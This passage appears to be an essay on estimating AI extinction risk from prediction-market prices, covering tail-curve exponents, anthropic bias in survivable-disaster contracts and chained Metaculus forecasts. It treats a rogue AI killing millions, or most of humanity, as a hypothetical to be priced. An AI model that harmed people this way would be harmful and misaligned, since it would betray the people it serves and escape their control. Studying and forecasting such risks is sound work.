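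The first column varies more than a thousandfold, and there is no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate α. Wars and earthquakes have such records, and Hanson concluded that most of the expected harm from them comes from events that kill most people on Earth. But AI disasters may not follow the same pattern. Some people expect a sudden jump from a few deaths to everyone dying, which no smooth curve would predict. *The curve of AI death* expresses doubt that anyone knows enough to be confident of such a jump.

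If the jump is real, contracts on smaller disasters will make AI look safer than it is. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur within three months, stood at 5% in March 2025. A commenter there, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that AI would kill everyone in most cases where this happened, so the question concerns the narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still works. If AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster this large, and 80% of such disasters leave no survivors, the contract should trade at about 1% by the earlier selection formula.

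The value of contracts on survivable disasters also depends on what the winnings will buy. An Australian reader of *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* was tempted to bet on nuclear war, expecting Australia's government to outlast most others. But the contracts paid in US dollars, which might be worth little after one. It can also be hard to define which disasters count. The creator of the questions on AI deaths couldn't decide whether to include a pandemic that began when a virus people had designed using AI escaped from a laboratory.

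So far, the prices come from very small markets. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* gave a 10% chance before 2035 and 78% before 2100, but only eight people had traded in it. Combining the 78% with Manifold's 14% for extinction gives an α of about 0.19, much closer to the top row of the table than to the others. The extinction price is a poll, so this estimate reflects the opinions of Manifold's users more than it measures α.

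Forecasters can also ask directly how likely a smaller disaster is to end in extinction, instead of assuming a curve. A user defending a price of 14% on the Manifold question about extinction before 2030 multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027, 48% that superintelligence follows within three years, 50% that the outcome is bad, 75% that a large AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people, and 40% that humanity then dies out. The product is 3.6%, but the user thought the true figure was much higher because if one step goes badly, the next probably will too. The 40% forecast also covers population collapses from any cause, so it may be too low for AI, which might well go on to kill everyone else after killing 95% of people.

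The later steps are the least certain. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity, with lower and upper quantiles of 15% and 87.5% among individual answers. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive at 66% if the response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 was insufficient and 4% if it was sufficient, but only two people had traded in it by May 2026. More traders wouldn't make these prices much more reliable, because almost nobody who bet on the population collapse could expect to be alive to collect.
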